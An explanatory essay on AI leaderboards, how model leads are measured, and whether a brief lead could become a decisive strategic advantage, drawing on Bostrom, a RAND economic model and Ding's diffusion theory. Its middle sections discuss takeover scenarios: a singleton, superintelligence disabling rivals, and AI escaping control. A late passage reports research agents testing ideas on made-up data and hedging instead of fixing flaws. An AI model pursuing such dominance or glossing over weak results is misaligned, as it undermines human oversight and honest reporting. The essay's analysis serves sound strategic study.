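# Does holding the top benchmark spot matter for AI risk or strategic advantage?

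## How models are ranked and how a lead is measured

On November 9, 2026, the American AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, a large language model that immediately took first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research institute Epoch AI uses to compare the general ability of AI models. It scored 174. The previous high was 169, held by GPT-6 Astra from Anthropic's rival OpenAI (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). By about a week later, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored roughly the same as Fable 5.2, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, described the two models as "the two that top our ECI".

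AI companies compete for the top spot, meaning first place on a public ranking of models at a given date, and they advertise new models as record-setting. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, Anthropic said that Fable 5.2 "sets a new bar in coding, finance, and the sciences". Another model now routinely takes first place, usually within weeks or months. The question is whether holding the top spot so briefly predicts anything important. It might predict commercial success, with users and revenue bringing the investment, staff and computing power a company needs to build its next model. It might also predict power for the developer's home country, or danger, if the most capable model is the one that can do the most harm.

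The top-ranked model may not be the most capable one, because rankings contain errors and developers can tune a model to do well on them. Even if it is, its lead may be too small for users to notice. A model can also rank first without being good enough for a given job. Hong gave six models, including the two leaders, real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

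### Votes, fitted scales and averages

A leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models. The best-known leaderboards work differently, so a ten-point gap on one can't be compared with a ten-point gap on another.

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, runs on human votes. A visitor types a request, two models answer it side by side, and the visitor picks the better answer without knowing which model wrote which. The site then turns the votes into ratings. A post from late 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena*, sets out the method of the research group that started the site. The ratings predict how often one model will beat another:

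probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had a rating of 1217 and an older version of GPT-4 had 1153. By the formula, that 64-point gap means voters should prefer the Turbo model's answer about 59% of the time. A 100-point gap corresponds to 64%, and a 10-point gap to about 51%. A single rating, such as 1217, is meaningful only in comparison with other ratings.

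LMSYS first used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. This suits chess players, who improve with practice, but a fixed version of a model does not improve. LMSYS therefore switched to a related method, the Bradley-Terry model, which uses all the votes at once, regardless of order, to find the ratings that make the recorded results most likely. It counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. The new ratings were steadier and had better margins of error.

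Arena still uses this method, with additions. In May 2026 it began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into two-model contests, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports two biases in them. Voters leaned towards the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage when another model from the same developer had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term to the fit to account for each bias. It also keeps separate boards for text, code, images and other uses, so a claim that a model is first on Arena needs to name the board. On the board for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, Arena considers votes and also what people do, such as whether they download the resulting file or ask the model to try again.

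The ECI needs no voters. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines the results of many benchmarks, which are standard tests with scored answers, into one scale. The difficulty is that no two models have results on quite the same set of tests, and some tests are much harder than others, so a plain average would reward whichever model had sat the easy ones. Epoch borrows a solution from school examinations called item response theory. Each model gets one unknown number for its capability, and each benchmark gets two, one for its difficulty and one for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score then follows an S-shaped curve:

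expected score = S(sharpness × (capability − difficulty))

S turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a more capable model should score higher. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the real results. For example, if one model scores 50% on a hard mathematics test and 90% on an easier coding test, and a second model scores 70% on the mathematics test but has no coding result, the fit places the second model higher and implies that it would score above 90% on the coding test. Epoch fixes the scale by setting GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, at 150.

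Every new result can shift the whole fit, so a model's score can change after its release. GPT-6 Astra had a score of 166 when Lee compared it with its rivals in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and 169 by November. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken the ECI record from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160. A later table from Epoch AI has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 161.29 to 161.00, so on those scores Fable 5 never took the record from it.

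Differences that small are well inside the margin of error, which is why Epoch gives ranges. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new way of fitting the scale that gives better-founded ranges and lets Epoch estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as tied for first place. Under the new method, Astra had a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 and a 72% probability of being more capable than Opus 5.5. This gave Astra a modest lead over Opus 5.5, with a 28% chance that it had no lead.

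The third and simplest kind of ranking is a weighted average of benchmark results, such as the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from benchmarks it runs itself. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the index combined ten tests of economically useful tasks in June 2026. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Fable 5.2 led the index in November with a score of 65 across nine sets of tests, averaging 45 minutes and $26.54 per task.

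An average is easy to understand, but it depends on which tests someone chooses and how they weight them. Suppose one model scores 80 on coding and 60 on science, and another scores 70 and 72. With equal weights, the second wins 71 to 70. If coding counts double, the first wins by more than two points. Changing the tests can also erase a lead, even when the models stay the same. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) found that Fable 5.1 led Astra by 66 to 61 on an outdated version of the Artificial Analysis index, but both scored 53 on the current one.

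Which model leads on the ECI also depends on the subject. Astra held the overall record when Lee wrote and led in mathematics with 170, but it scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. In late November, when Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were about level on the ECI, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues' *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark of 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology, but judged it poor at software engineering. A company can often find a ranking that supports calling its model the best.

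### Whose lead it is

"OpenAI is ahead" can refer to a single model version (one fixed set of trained parameters), to a company with a series of versions, or to the United States. These leads come and go at very different speeds. Epoch AI's table of ECI scores shows how, for the winter of 2025–26:

| Release date | New leader on the ECI | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.7 |
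| February 5, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 |
| March 5, 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.9 |
| April 23, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.3 |

The top model changed three times in under five months, but its developer was always OpenAI. Anthropic came close in February, when it released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex and its model scored 0.3 points less. The lead was less contested between countries, since every model that came near the top was American. The best Chinese model in the table, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max of May 2026, scored 153.2, about eight points below GPT-5.5 Pro.

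Whether the lead of a model version, a developer or a country matters most depends on the outcome. The developer's lead matters most for revenue, and the country's for national power. How long a single version stays in first place gets the most attention but is the least informative about either outcome, because a company loses nothing when its own new model replaces its old one at the top. This happened on the Artificial Analysis index in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5 led in June with a score of 60, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* soon reported the company's cheaper Claude Opus 5 in first place with 61.

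These leads are all measured among models that outsiders can test. The frontier usually means the highest capability among models released by a given date, but companies also have models they hold back or share only with approved customers. For example, independent testers could not evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it to the public. Epoch AI's table lists a mathematics system from Google DeepMind as unreleased and has no ECI score for it.

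Fast followers are developers that match the frontier some months after the leaders, often at lower cost. Several of the strongest are Chinese, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, and they have published many of their models as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot take back an open-weight model. Not every follower publishes its best weights. Alibaba, for example, sells access to Qwen3.7-Max but keeps the weights private. Leaders sometimes release open-weight models too. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before GPT-5, and it scored almost ten points lower than GPT-5.

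### Points and months

There are two ways to measure a lead. The vertical gap is the difference in score on a given day. The horizontal gap is how long ago the leader had the follower's current score. The names come from a chart with time on the horizontal axis and score on the vertical axis.

A lead can grow in points while staying the same in time. Suppose a leader starts at 100 and gains 2 points a month for six months, then 4 points a month, and a follower repeats every score exactly three months later. The follower stays three months behind, but the gap in points grows from 6 to 12.

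| Month | Leader | Follower | Gap in points | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 94 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 112 | 106 | 6 | 3 |
| 9 | 124 | 112 | 12 | 3 |
| 12 | 136 | 124 | 12 | 3 |

Between months 6 and 9, the gap in points doubles because the leader and the follower are both progressing faster. The follower is still three months behind, so someone looking only at scores would wrongly conclude that the leader is pulling away.

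Something similar happened on the ECI. Epoch AI estimated that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, so a five-point lead equalled seven and a half months of progress at the older pace and equals four at the newer one. Fable 5.2 led GPT-6 Astra by five points in November, which put Anthropic four months ahead by this conversion, yet OpenAI drew about level in a week. The conversion is correct as a measure of average progress, but real models arrive in jumps, and OpenAI's next jump was already close.

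The horizontal gap can also be calculated from release dates, without averaging. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this for open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index. It takes the open model's release date and subtracts the earliest date on which any closed model had reached the same score. In June 2026 the best open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, with a score of 51. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that score 3.4 months earlier. The leading closed model, Fable 5, already scored 60.

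On the ECI, the same calculation puts GLM-5.2 nearly seven months behind. It scored 152.7, and the first closed model to reach that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025. The same model in the same month was therefore either 3.4 or about 7 months behind, depending on whose tests one trusts. A gap in months depends on every choice behind the ranking, though it sounds more solid than a gap in points.

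Both calculations use a level that the follower has already reached. The catch-up lag is the time between a leader first reaching a level and a follower matching it, so nobody can yet know the lag for the leader's newest level. In June 2026, for example, one could calculate how long open-weight developers had taken to match GPT-5.4, but only forecast how long they would take to match Fable 5.

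## The view that an early lead can become permanent

OpenAI took about a week to match Fable 5.2. Some researchers expect this kind of catching up to stop one day. They think the first developer to build AI that can improve itself may pull ahead so quickly that its rivals never catch up. If they are right, who is ahead when that process begins matters far more than who holds the top spot in an ordinary month.

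The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this case in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. He says a project has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead in technology and other resources is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The project could then disable its competitors and set up a singleton, his word for a single decision-making body that can settle the world's major problems. A singleton could be a democracy, a tyranny or an AI system.

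The term has spread beyond philosophy. In a 2025 letter, which Sam Roggeveen quotes in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, the China writer Dan Wang describes how people in Silicon Valley imagine such an advantage. They think a superintelligent system might cripple an adversary's military command by cyberattack, or improve itself until rivals could no longer catch up with its owner scientifically. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, comparable perhaps only with nuclear weapons.

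### Why the speed of takeoff matters

Bostrom compares the leading project's head start with the length of the takeoff, his term for AI's transition from roughly human ability to far beyond it. According to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), he defines a fast takeoff as lasting minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. In a fast takeoff, the first project almost certainly finishes before the second begins. In a slow one, several projects go through the transition together and none gets far enough ahead to dominate. A moderate takeoff could have either outcome.

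To see how far ahead a leader usually is, Bostrom tabulated six technologies for which the United States and the Soviet Union competed.

| Technology | First country | Second country | Approximate gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States | 4 |
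| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States | 1 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union | 60 |

All six gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. The sample is small, and the weapons and rockets in it all needed factories and test sites, which software does not. Bostrom thought mathematical inventions might be a closer comparison, but he had few examples. The best was public-key cryptography, which British government cryptographers knew about in the early 1970s, some years before academics published it.

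The fission bomb also shows that a long lead in a powerful weapon need not become permanent. The United States was the only country with the bomb for about four years and did not take over the world. Readers argued about whether it could have in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. A leader also has to be willing to use its advantage, and Bostrom thought a superintelligent AI would be more likely to do so than a group of people.

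A modest lead is more dangerous if takeoff starts slowly and then speeds up. Suppose a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point at which the system contributes more to its own improvement than people do, and three more months to reach superintelligence. If a second project is six months behind, it will still be three months short of the crossover when the leader reaches superintelligence. The leader then has three months to act before the follower's progress begins to accelerate.

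Bostrom also gives a formula. The rate of improvement equals the effort applied to the system divided by how hard it is to improve. In one of his examples, people's steady work doubles the system's capability every 18 months until the crossover, and improvement gets easier as capability rises. From the crossover on,

rate of improvement = (people's effort + the system's own capability) × the system's capability

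The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold in almost 18 months. By then, a follower three months behind on the same path would have reached only about eight times its crossover level. The leader would be more than 100 times as capable as the follower while still three months ahead.

That result depends on improvement getting easier. If it stays equally hard, Bostrom's formula gives ordinary exponential growth, and a follower three months behind always has the same fraction of the leader's capability. If it gets harder fast enough, the follower closes in.

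Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who wrote a dissenting note for Grace's reading group, doubted that the jump would be large enough. He wrote that new technologies usually spread because a small group with a better tool still does less research than the rest of the world. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else, which he thought possible but unlikely. By the same arithmetic, a company that spent $50 billion would need a 200-fold increase.

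### How a lead could feed itself

People who expect leads to grow point to three feedback loops. Better AI can speed up AI research, which produces still better AI. Revenue from a strong model can pay for more chips and data centres, so the company can train and run more models. Users can supply data on where a model fails, which helps the developer improve it and attract more users.

Whether the lead grows also depends on how quickly rivals copy the leader. Suppose a leader is three months ahead, measured in months of work at the follower's speed. Without copying, the gap stays at three months if both do research at the same speed. If the leader works 1.5 times as fast, it gains half a month of work every month, and if it works twice as fast, it gains a whole month. If copying closes a tenth of the remaining gap each month, it takes 0.3 months off the lead in the first month, and more in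 later months if the lead grows.

| Leader's research speed | Gap after 12 months, no copying | Gap after 24 months, no copying | Gap after 12 months, with copying | Gap after 24 months, with copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 3 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1.5x | 9 | 15 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| 2x | 15 | 27 | 8.0 | 9.4 |

If the follower doesn't copy the leader's work, the gap widens for as long as the leader is faster. With copying, a three-month lead shrinks unless the leader is more than 1.3 times as fast as the follower, because the follower recovers 0.3 months of work each month. Even if the leader is twice as fast, the gap never exceeds ten months, because at that point copying cancels out the leader's gains.

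These assumed speeds stay fixed, but the feedback argument is that a bigger lead makes the leader faster. Suppose that each month of lead adds 15 percentage points to the leader's research speed. A leader three months ahead then works at 1.45 times the follower's speed, so each month it gains 0.45 months of work on the follower and loses 0.3 to copying. The gap grows by 5% a month without limit, reaching 9.7 months after two years and 56 after five. If each month of lead adds only 5 points, the same leader gains 0.15 and loses 0.3, and its lead shrinks to under a month within two years. Whether the lead grows or shrinks is therefore sensitive to the strength of the feedback.

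### Sytsma's model of two economies

Sytsma (2026) applies the same reasoning to whole economies in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the American research organisation RAND. The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, in a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do any work a person can. Sytsma asks when a temporary lead turns into a "decisive economic advantage", where the leader's income pulls away and nothing the follower can realistically do restores the balance.

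The model tracks the gap between the blocs in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much computing hardware they have. Three equations say how fast each gap changes:

change in technology gap = head start + a × technology gap + b × usage gap

change in usage gap = head start + c × usage gap + d × technology gap − hardware penalty

change in hardware gap = head start + e × hardware gap + f × income gap

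The head start lasts for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. After that, the outcome depends on the other numbers. The values of c and e are always negative, so a lead in usage or hardware fades as rivals copy and invest, unless the other gaps sustain it. The value of a can be negative or positive. At −0.14, a technology lead halves about every five years. A positive value means that better AI speeds up AI research enough to more than offset the spread of ideas, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion.

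A lead can also grow when a is negative. Wide use of AI yields experience that improves it (b), and better AI gets used more widely (d). The gaps grow if b × d is larger than a × c. In one of Sytsma's examples, a and c are both −0.2 and b and d are both 0.9, so a × c is 0.04 and b × d is 0.81, and the lead compounds easily. In another example, where AI progress stalls, a × c is 0.0625 and b × d is 0.005, so the two blocs return to parity.

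The hardware penalty applies when the leader tries to use more AI than its chips, data centres and power supply allow. The penalty slows the leader, but it also favours richer countries, which can spend their extra income on hardware (f). That hardware lets them use more AI, which improves the technology and raises their income again. Sytsma calls this a hardware moat, and it can work even when the underlying ideas spread fairly freely.

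Nobody knows the right parameter values for an economy with AGI, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In roughly a fifth of the runs, the lead faded. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires it to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. In the rest, the gap grew more slowly, and by year 20 the leader's income was only about 30% higher than the follower's on average.

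Leads faded about as often after a three-month head start as after a two-year one, with 20% to 24% of runs converging. The length of the head start mainly affected how extreme the divergence became. With a three-month head start and slow investment, 39% of runs reached the 100-fold gap, compared with 62% for a two-year head start and fast investment. A brief lead can therefore become a lasting one in this model, but the leader is ahead in technology, use and hardware at once, which is much more than holding first place on a leaderboard.

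Self-improving AI accounts for nearly all of the extreme outcomes. In 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached the 100-fold gap, a was positive. Hardware moats drove 80 of the others, and the loop between use and quality drove only two, because wider use usually ran into a hardware shortage first. But these shares partly reflect the ranges that Sytsma chose. Values of a ranged from −0.30 to 0.50, so more than 60% of draws assumed an intelligence explosion from the start. Roughly 78% of those runs reached the 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. The finding that half of all runs end in extreme dominance therefore mostly follows from the assumption that self-improvement outpaces the spread of ideas in most cases, and it is not an estimate of how likely dominance is.

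The upper limit of 0.50 also rests on rough guesses. Sytsma started from an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months and assumed that automated research would quadruple that pace. Sytsma then assumed that half of the improvement would count towards the quality of AI and that a quarter of the extra speed would remain as a lasting gap after rivals copied the rest.

Even a compounding lead takes time to become overwhelming, which gives the follower time to respond. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median of about 10 years to the 100-fold gap with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one, though some of the fastest runs took three. In the full report, Sytsma tested a policy of restricting the leader's chips, supply chains and investment once its income was five times the follower's. The strongest version prevented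 the 100-fold gap in 93% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only about 12% of cases with one. Starting the restrictions earlier helped more than making them stricter.

Sytsma states that the model measures income gaps, not military or geopolitical power. A country with 100 times its rival's income could probably outspend it on weapons, but whether it could force its rival to obey depends on alliances, nuclear deterrence and political choices. The model leaves these out, along with third countries and AI that escapes human control. It also assumes that the forces helping a follower catch up stay equally strong however far behind it falls. Sytsma notes that if a larger gap gave the follower more to copy, some runs in which the gap now grows without limit would settle at a very large but fixed gap.

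### What happens if insights leak

An intelligence explosion need not make a lead permanent if rivals can obtain its results. Suppose a company uses each model to build the next, and a rival steals the third. The rival can use it to build a fourth without having paid to develop the first two, and might even take the lead after spending far less. A reader of Grace's summary raised a similar point against Bostrom, asking why a government that could see the leader's code would not simply run it.

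Bostrom replies that copying takes time. In *Superintelligence* he argued that a project might need many months to switch to a better approach, even if it could watch its rival closely. He made the same point about public research in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017): the originator of an idea may have a temporary monopoly even when everyone is free to use it, because others still need time to put it into practice. This reply is strong only if progress is very fast. At an ordinary pace, a three-month delay in copying leaves the follower slightly behind. In Bostrom's example of accelerating growth, the same delay is the difference between a thousandfold gain and an eightfold one.

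Whether a lead lasts also depends on why the leader is faster. In the worked example, a leader at twice the follower's speed is 15 months of work ahead after a year if nobody copies. If the follower then steals the leader's model, the gap drops to zero. It stays there if the leader was faster because of its model, since the follower now has the same help. If the leader was faster because it had more computing power, the gap grows back to 12 months of work within a year. Another commenter on Grace's post pointed out that a stolen model may not run well on the thief's hardware.

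A leader can also try to prevent leaks. Bostrom notes that companies lose secrets when employees leave or take bribes, and that a project run mostly by AI would have fewer people who could do either. He adds that a follower that falls too far behind may no longer understand the leader's work well enough to copy it. Wang, by contrast, expects Chinese developers to follow closely behind any American superintelligence, just as other countries followed the United States to the atomic bomb, unless the advantage is immediately decisive.

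The leader's simplest protection is to keep its best model private, use it for research, and sell a weaker one. It would then earn less revenue and collect less user data, which would weaken two of the feedback loops that are supposed to widen its lead.

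## The view that leads are short and widespread use matters more

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks that countries gain power from a new technology mainly by using it widely, and much less by inventing it first. If that is also true of AI, a few weeks in the top spot give a country very little advantage. Even a year's lead may not help much until people put the better model to work, and a developer that keeps its best model to itself prevents its own country's firms, hospitals and armed forces from using it.

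### Ding's theory of diffusion

Ding set out the theory in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). It is about general-purpose technologies such as electricity, whose many uses end up changing most of the economy. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of reviews of the book, explain that Ding uses the term for technologies that keep improving, apply to many kinds of work, and combine well with other advances.

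An older theory holds that a country rises by dominating the most important new industries of its time, which scholars call leading sectors. Ding thinks the larger gain comes from using a new technology widely across the economy. Suppose a new industry makes up 3% of a country's economy. If the country doubles that industry's output, the economy grows by 3%. If instead it uses a new technology to raise productivity by 1% a year across four-fifths of the economy, the economy is about 18% larger after 20 years.

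For a new technology to spread widely, a country needs not only a few brilliant inventors but also many ordinary engineers who can adapt it to a particular factory or office, schools that train them, and links between universities and industry. This work is slow, and the economist Zvi Griliches argued that it can take a generation to get the best out of a new technology in a single sector. Robert Solow, another economist, remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the productivity boom came in the 1990s.

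Ding's account of the Second Industrial Revolution, in the late nineteenth century, shows the difference between the two theories. Britain started out ahead. During the First Industrial Revolution, its trade associations had supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs, so machinery and factories spread quickly. Germany then took the lead in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time, and had star scientists and inventors. Scholars who favor the leading-sector theory treat Germany as their model case.

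Germany gained a world-leading chemical industry, but it was the United States that overtook Britain. American firms scaled up basic chemical processes in many different industries. They also had the "American system" of manufacturing, which used specialised machines to make interchangeable parts, and they spread machine tools, the powered machines that cut and shape metal. A country with plenty of machine tools can make guns, sewing machines and bicycles more cheaply. Ding credits the spread of these tools for the burst in American productivity.

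Inventing a technology first may also help a country spread it, in which case the two theories would predict the same winner. Wei and Solingen, two of the reviewers, think the case of Japan answers this objection. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, and the leading-sector theory implied that Japan would overtake the United States. It didn't, and computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, which then boomed in the 1990s.

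Japan may not be a clean test, though. David Kang, another reviewer, argues that China is likely to catch up with the United States but Japan never was. Japan had about half as many people, so it would have needed roughly twice the output per person to match the American economy. It could have spread computers as well as the United States did and still had a smaller economy.

Daniel Drezner finds the history persuasive but objects that the theory only works in hindsight, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. That is less of a worry for AI, which people already use in many fields, but his other point is harder to answer.

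He notes that if a shift in power begins decades before anyone can see it, governments have little reason to act on it in time. The same delay means nobody can yet test the theory on AI, although Ding judges the United States better placed than China to spread the technology.

### Why Ding doubts a sudden advantage

Ding also disputes the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. In *Inside China's AI Strategy*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, he said that a small lead is unlikely to grow so fast that the other country can't catch up, and that there is little evidence for the smooth self-improvement this would require. He expects AI to work more like electricity, gradually improving many weapons and industries, but thinks people picture it as a bomb or missile that a country can count and stockpile.

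Ding says American policymakers worry more about a cyberattack that disables an enemy all at once. He responds with the example of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Iran had not connected the centrifuges to the internet, so the attackers needed someone to carry the software in. They also needed a replica of the site for testing. According to Ding, the scholar Rebecca Slayton calculated that writing the software was a very small part of the cost. Better AI would reduce that part but leave most of the cost unchanged.

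He adds that defenders can use AI too, and cites work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe on how defenders benefit when both sides put more resources into a contest, because defenders can eventually cover all their weak points. This is a good argument against worrying about a lead of a few weeks, but it is less reassuring about a very large lead because it depends on the defender having AI of similar quality.

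### Organisations as the bottleneck

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make a similar argument about organisations. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society more than the speed of progress in capabilities will.

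Kapoor and colleagues place this position on a chart that sorts people by how seriously they take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable model and its effects. They say many AI chief executives take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's harshest critics, who concentrate on slowing down the models. Others take only the obstacles seriously and want to protect existing institutions from change. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously, which they say few people do.

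Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Suppose that finding a new drug takes four years and testing it in patients takes six. A company whose AI finds the drug instantly gets it to patients in six years. A rival whose much worse AI takes six months to find it gets there in six and a half, so the first company's huge lead in AI gives it only a small lead in medicine. A country that found a way to test drugs safely in three years would gain far more than it would from the better model. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want to know how to make testing faster, for instance by simulating some of it on computers.

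They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think a strategy of keeping AI in a few hands will work. They would rather make society more resilient to misuse and accidents, which they call the most neglected defence.

### If rivals are nearly as good and cheaper

The business version of the argument is that AI models are becoming a commodity, a product like wheat or petrol that people buy mostly on price. If a competitor that quickly catches up sells a nearly equal model for much less, customers have little reason to pay extra for the leader's.

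Suppose a correctly finished task is worth $10 to a customer, and the top-ranked model finishes 90% of tasks while the follower's model finishes 85%. The top-ranked model is then worth 50 cents more per task, which is the most its developer can charge above the follower's price. If customers buy 100 million tasks a month and the follower catches up after three months, the lead brings in at most $150 million extra. That has to cover whatever the developer spent to get there first. The lead brings in nothing extra on easy tasks that both models always finish.

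The argument is weaker for long jobs, because small differences in accuracy compound. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 20-step job about 82% of the time, while one that gets each step right 97% of the time completes it about 54% of the time. Customers with jobs like that might pay a lot for a two-point advantage, but only spending data can show how many such customers there are.

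The number of competitors matters too. Lambert (2026) writes in *Lossy self-improvement* that two or perhaps three labs with the best models and the resources to build the next ones are forming an oligopoly. Prices in an oligopoly can stay well above cost, so a company could earn a good deal from being in the leading group even if it earned almost nothing from being first within it.

### What changes if the technology does research

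Unlike electricity, AI already helps to build better versions of itself. Wei and Solingen ask whether this makes AI a special case, in which its ability to replicate itself drives its spread. AEI's *the coming acceleration* argues that steam engines, electricity and the internet took decades to spread fully, and that self-improving AI could shorten this to years.

Faster spread would not necessarily help the inventor, because other countries could also adopt the technology faster. Faster research that only the leader can do is a bigger problem for Ding's analogy.

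Kapoor and colleagues say they take seriously the possibility that AI might automate AI research, and they have started testing for it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, one got a 2 and the other a 1.

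The agents had some good ideas but gave up on them quickly, sometimes after testing them on poor or made-up data. Both left more than half of their budget for AI model calls unspent. When their own automated reviews found problems, they added caveats instead of trying something else. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that they are known for one side of this debate.

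Later tests by other groups, which included some newer models, point the same way. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the published method's improvement. In *Introducing RSI Bench* (December 2026), Yi and Gosai gave 13 models 45 research tasks and measured how far each got from a starting score towards a perfect one. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 29.7%, just ahead of Fable 5.2 with 27.4%. People may not be able to reach a perfect score either, so these figures don't show how far the models are from human researchers.

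However, AI can speed up research without doing all of it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's scores improved as much in a year as they previously would have in two, as Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty.

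Eight times the code and twice the progress is roughly what one would expect if code is only part of the work. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article in their newsletter, Kapoor and Narayanan make this point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

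overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If AI does half of the work 100 times faster, research overall goes only about twice as fast. The other half might be limited by computing power or by data from real-world experiments. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that if these bottlenecks prove easy to remove, we should expect "dramatic returns". They also expect fast progress on tasks with a clear measure of success, such as making models cheaper to run.

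The same formula shows when a better model would let its owner widen its lead. Suppose the leader's AI does its share of the research 100 times faster than people, and the follower's AI does the same share ten times faster than people.

| Share of research that AI speeds up | Leader's overall speed-up | Follower's overall speed-up | Leader's speed relative to follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0x | 1.8x | 1.1x |
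| 90% | 9.2x | 5.3x | 1.7x |
| 99% | 50.3x | 9.2x | 5.5x |

With half of the research still at human speed, the leader's far better AI makes it only about 9% faster than the follower. In the earlier example of a three-month lead, where copying closed a tenth of the gap each month, the leader had to be more than 1.3 times as fast to stay ahead. With the speeds in this table, the leader passes that threshold when AI can do about 78% of the research. So the disagreement is partly about how much of the research AI can do, which nobody has measured well.

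There is also a reason to expect that number to rise sooner in AI research than elsewhere. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra sums up Narayanan's view that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop.

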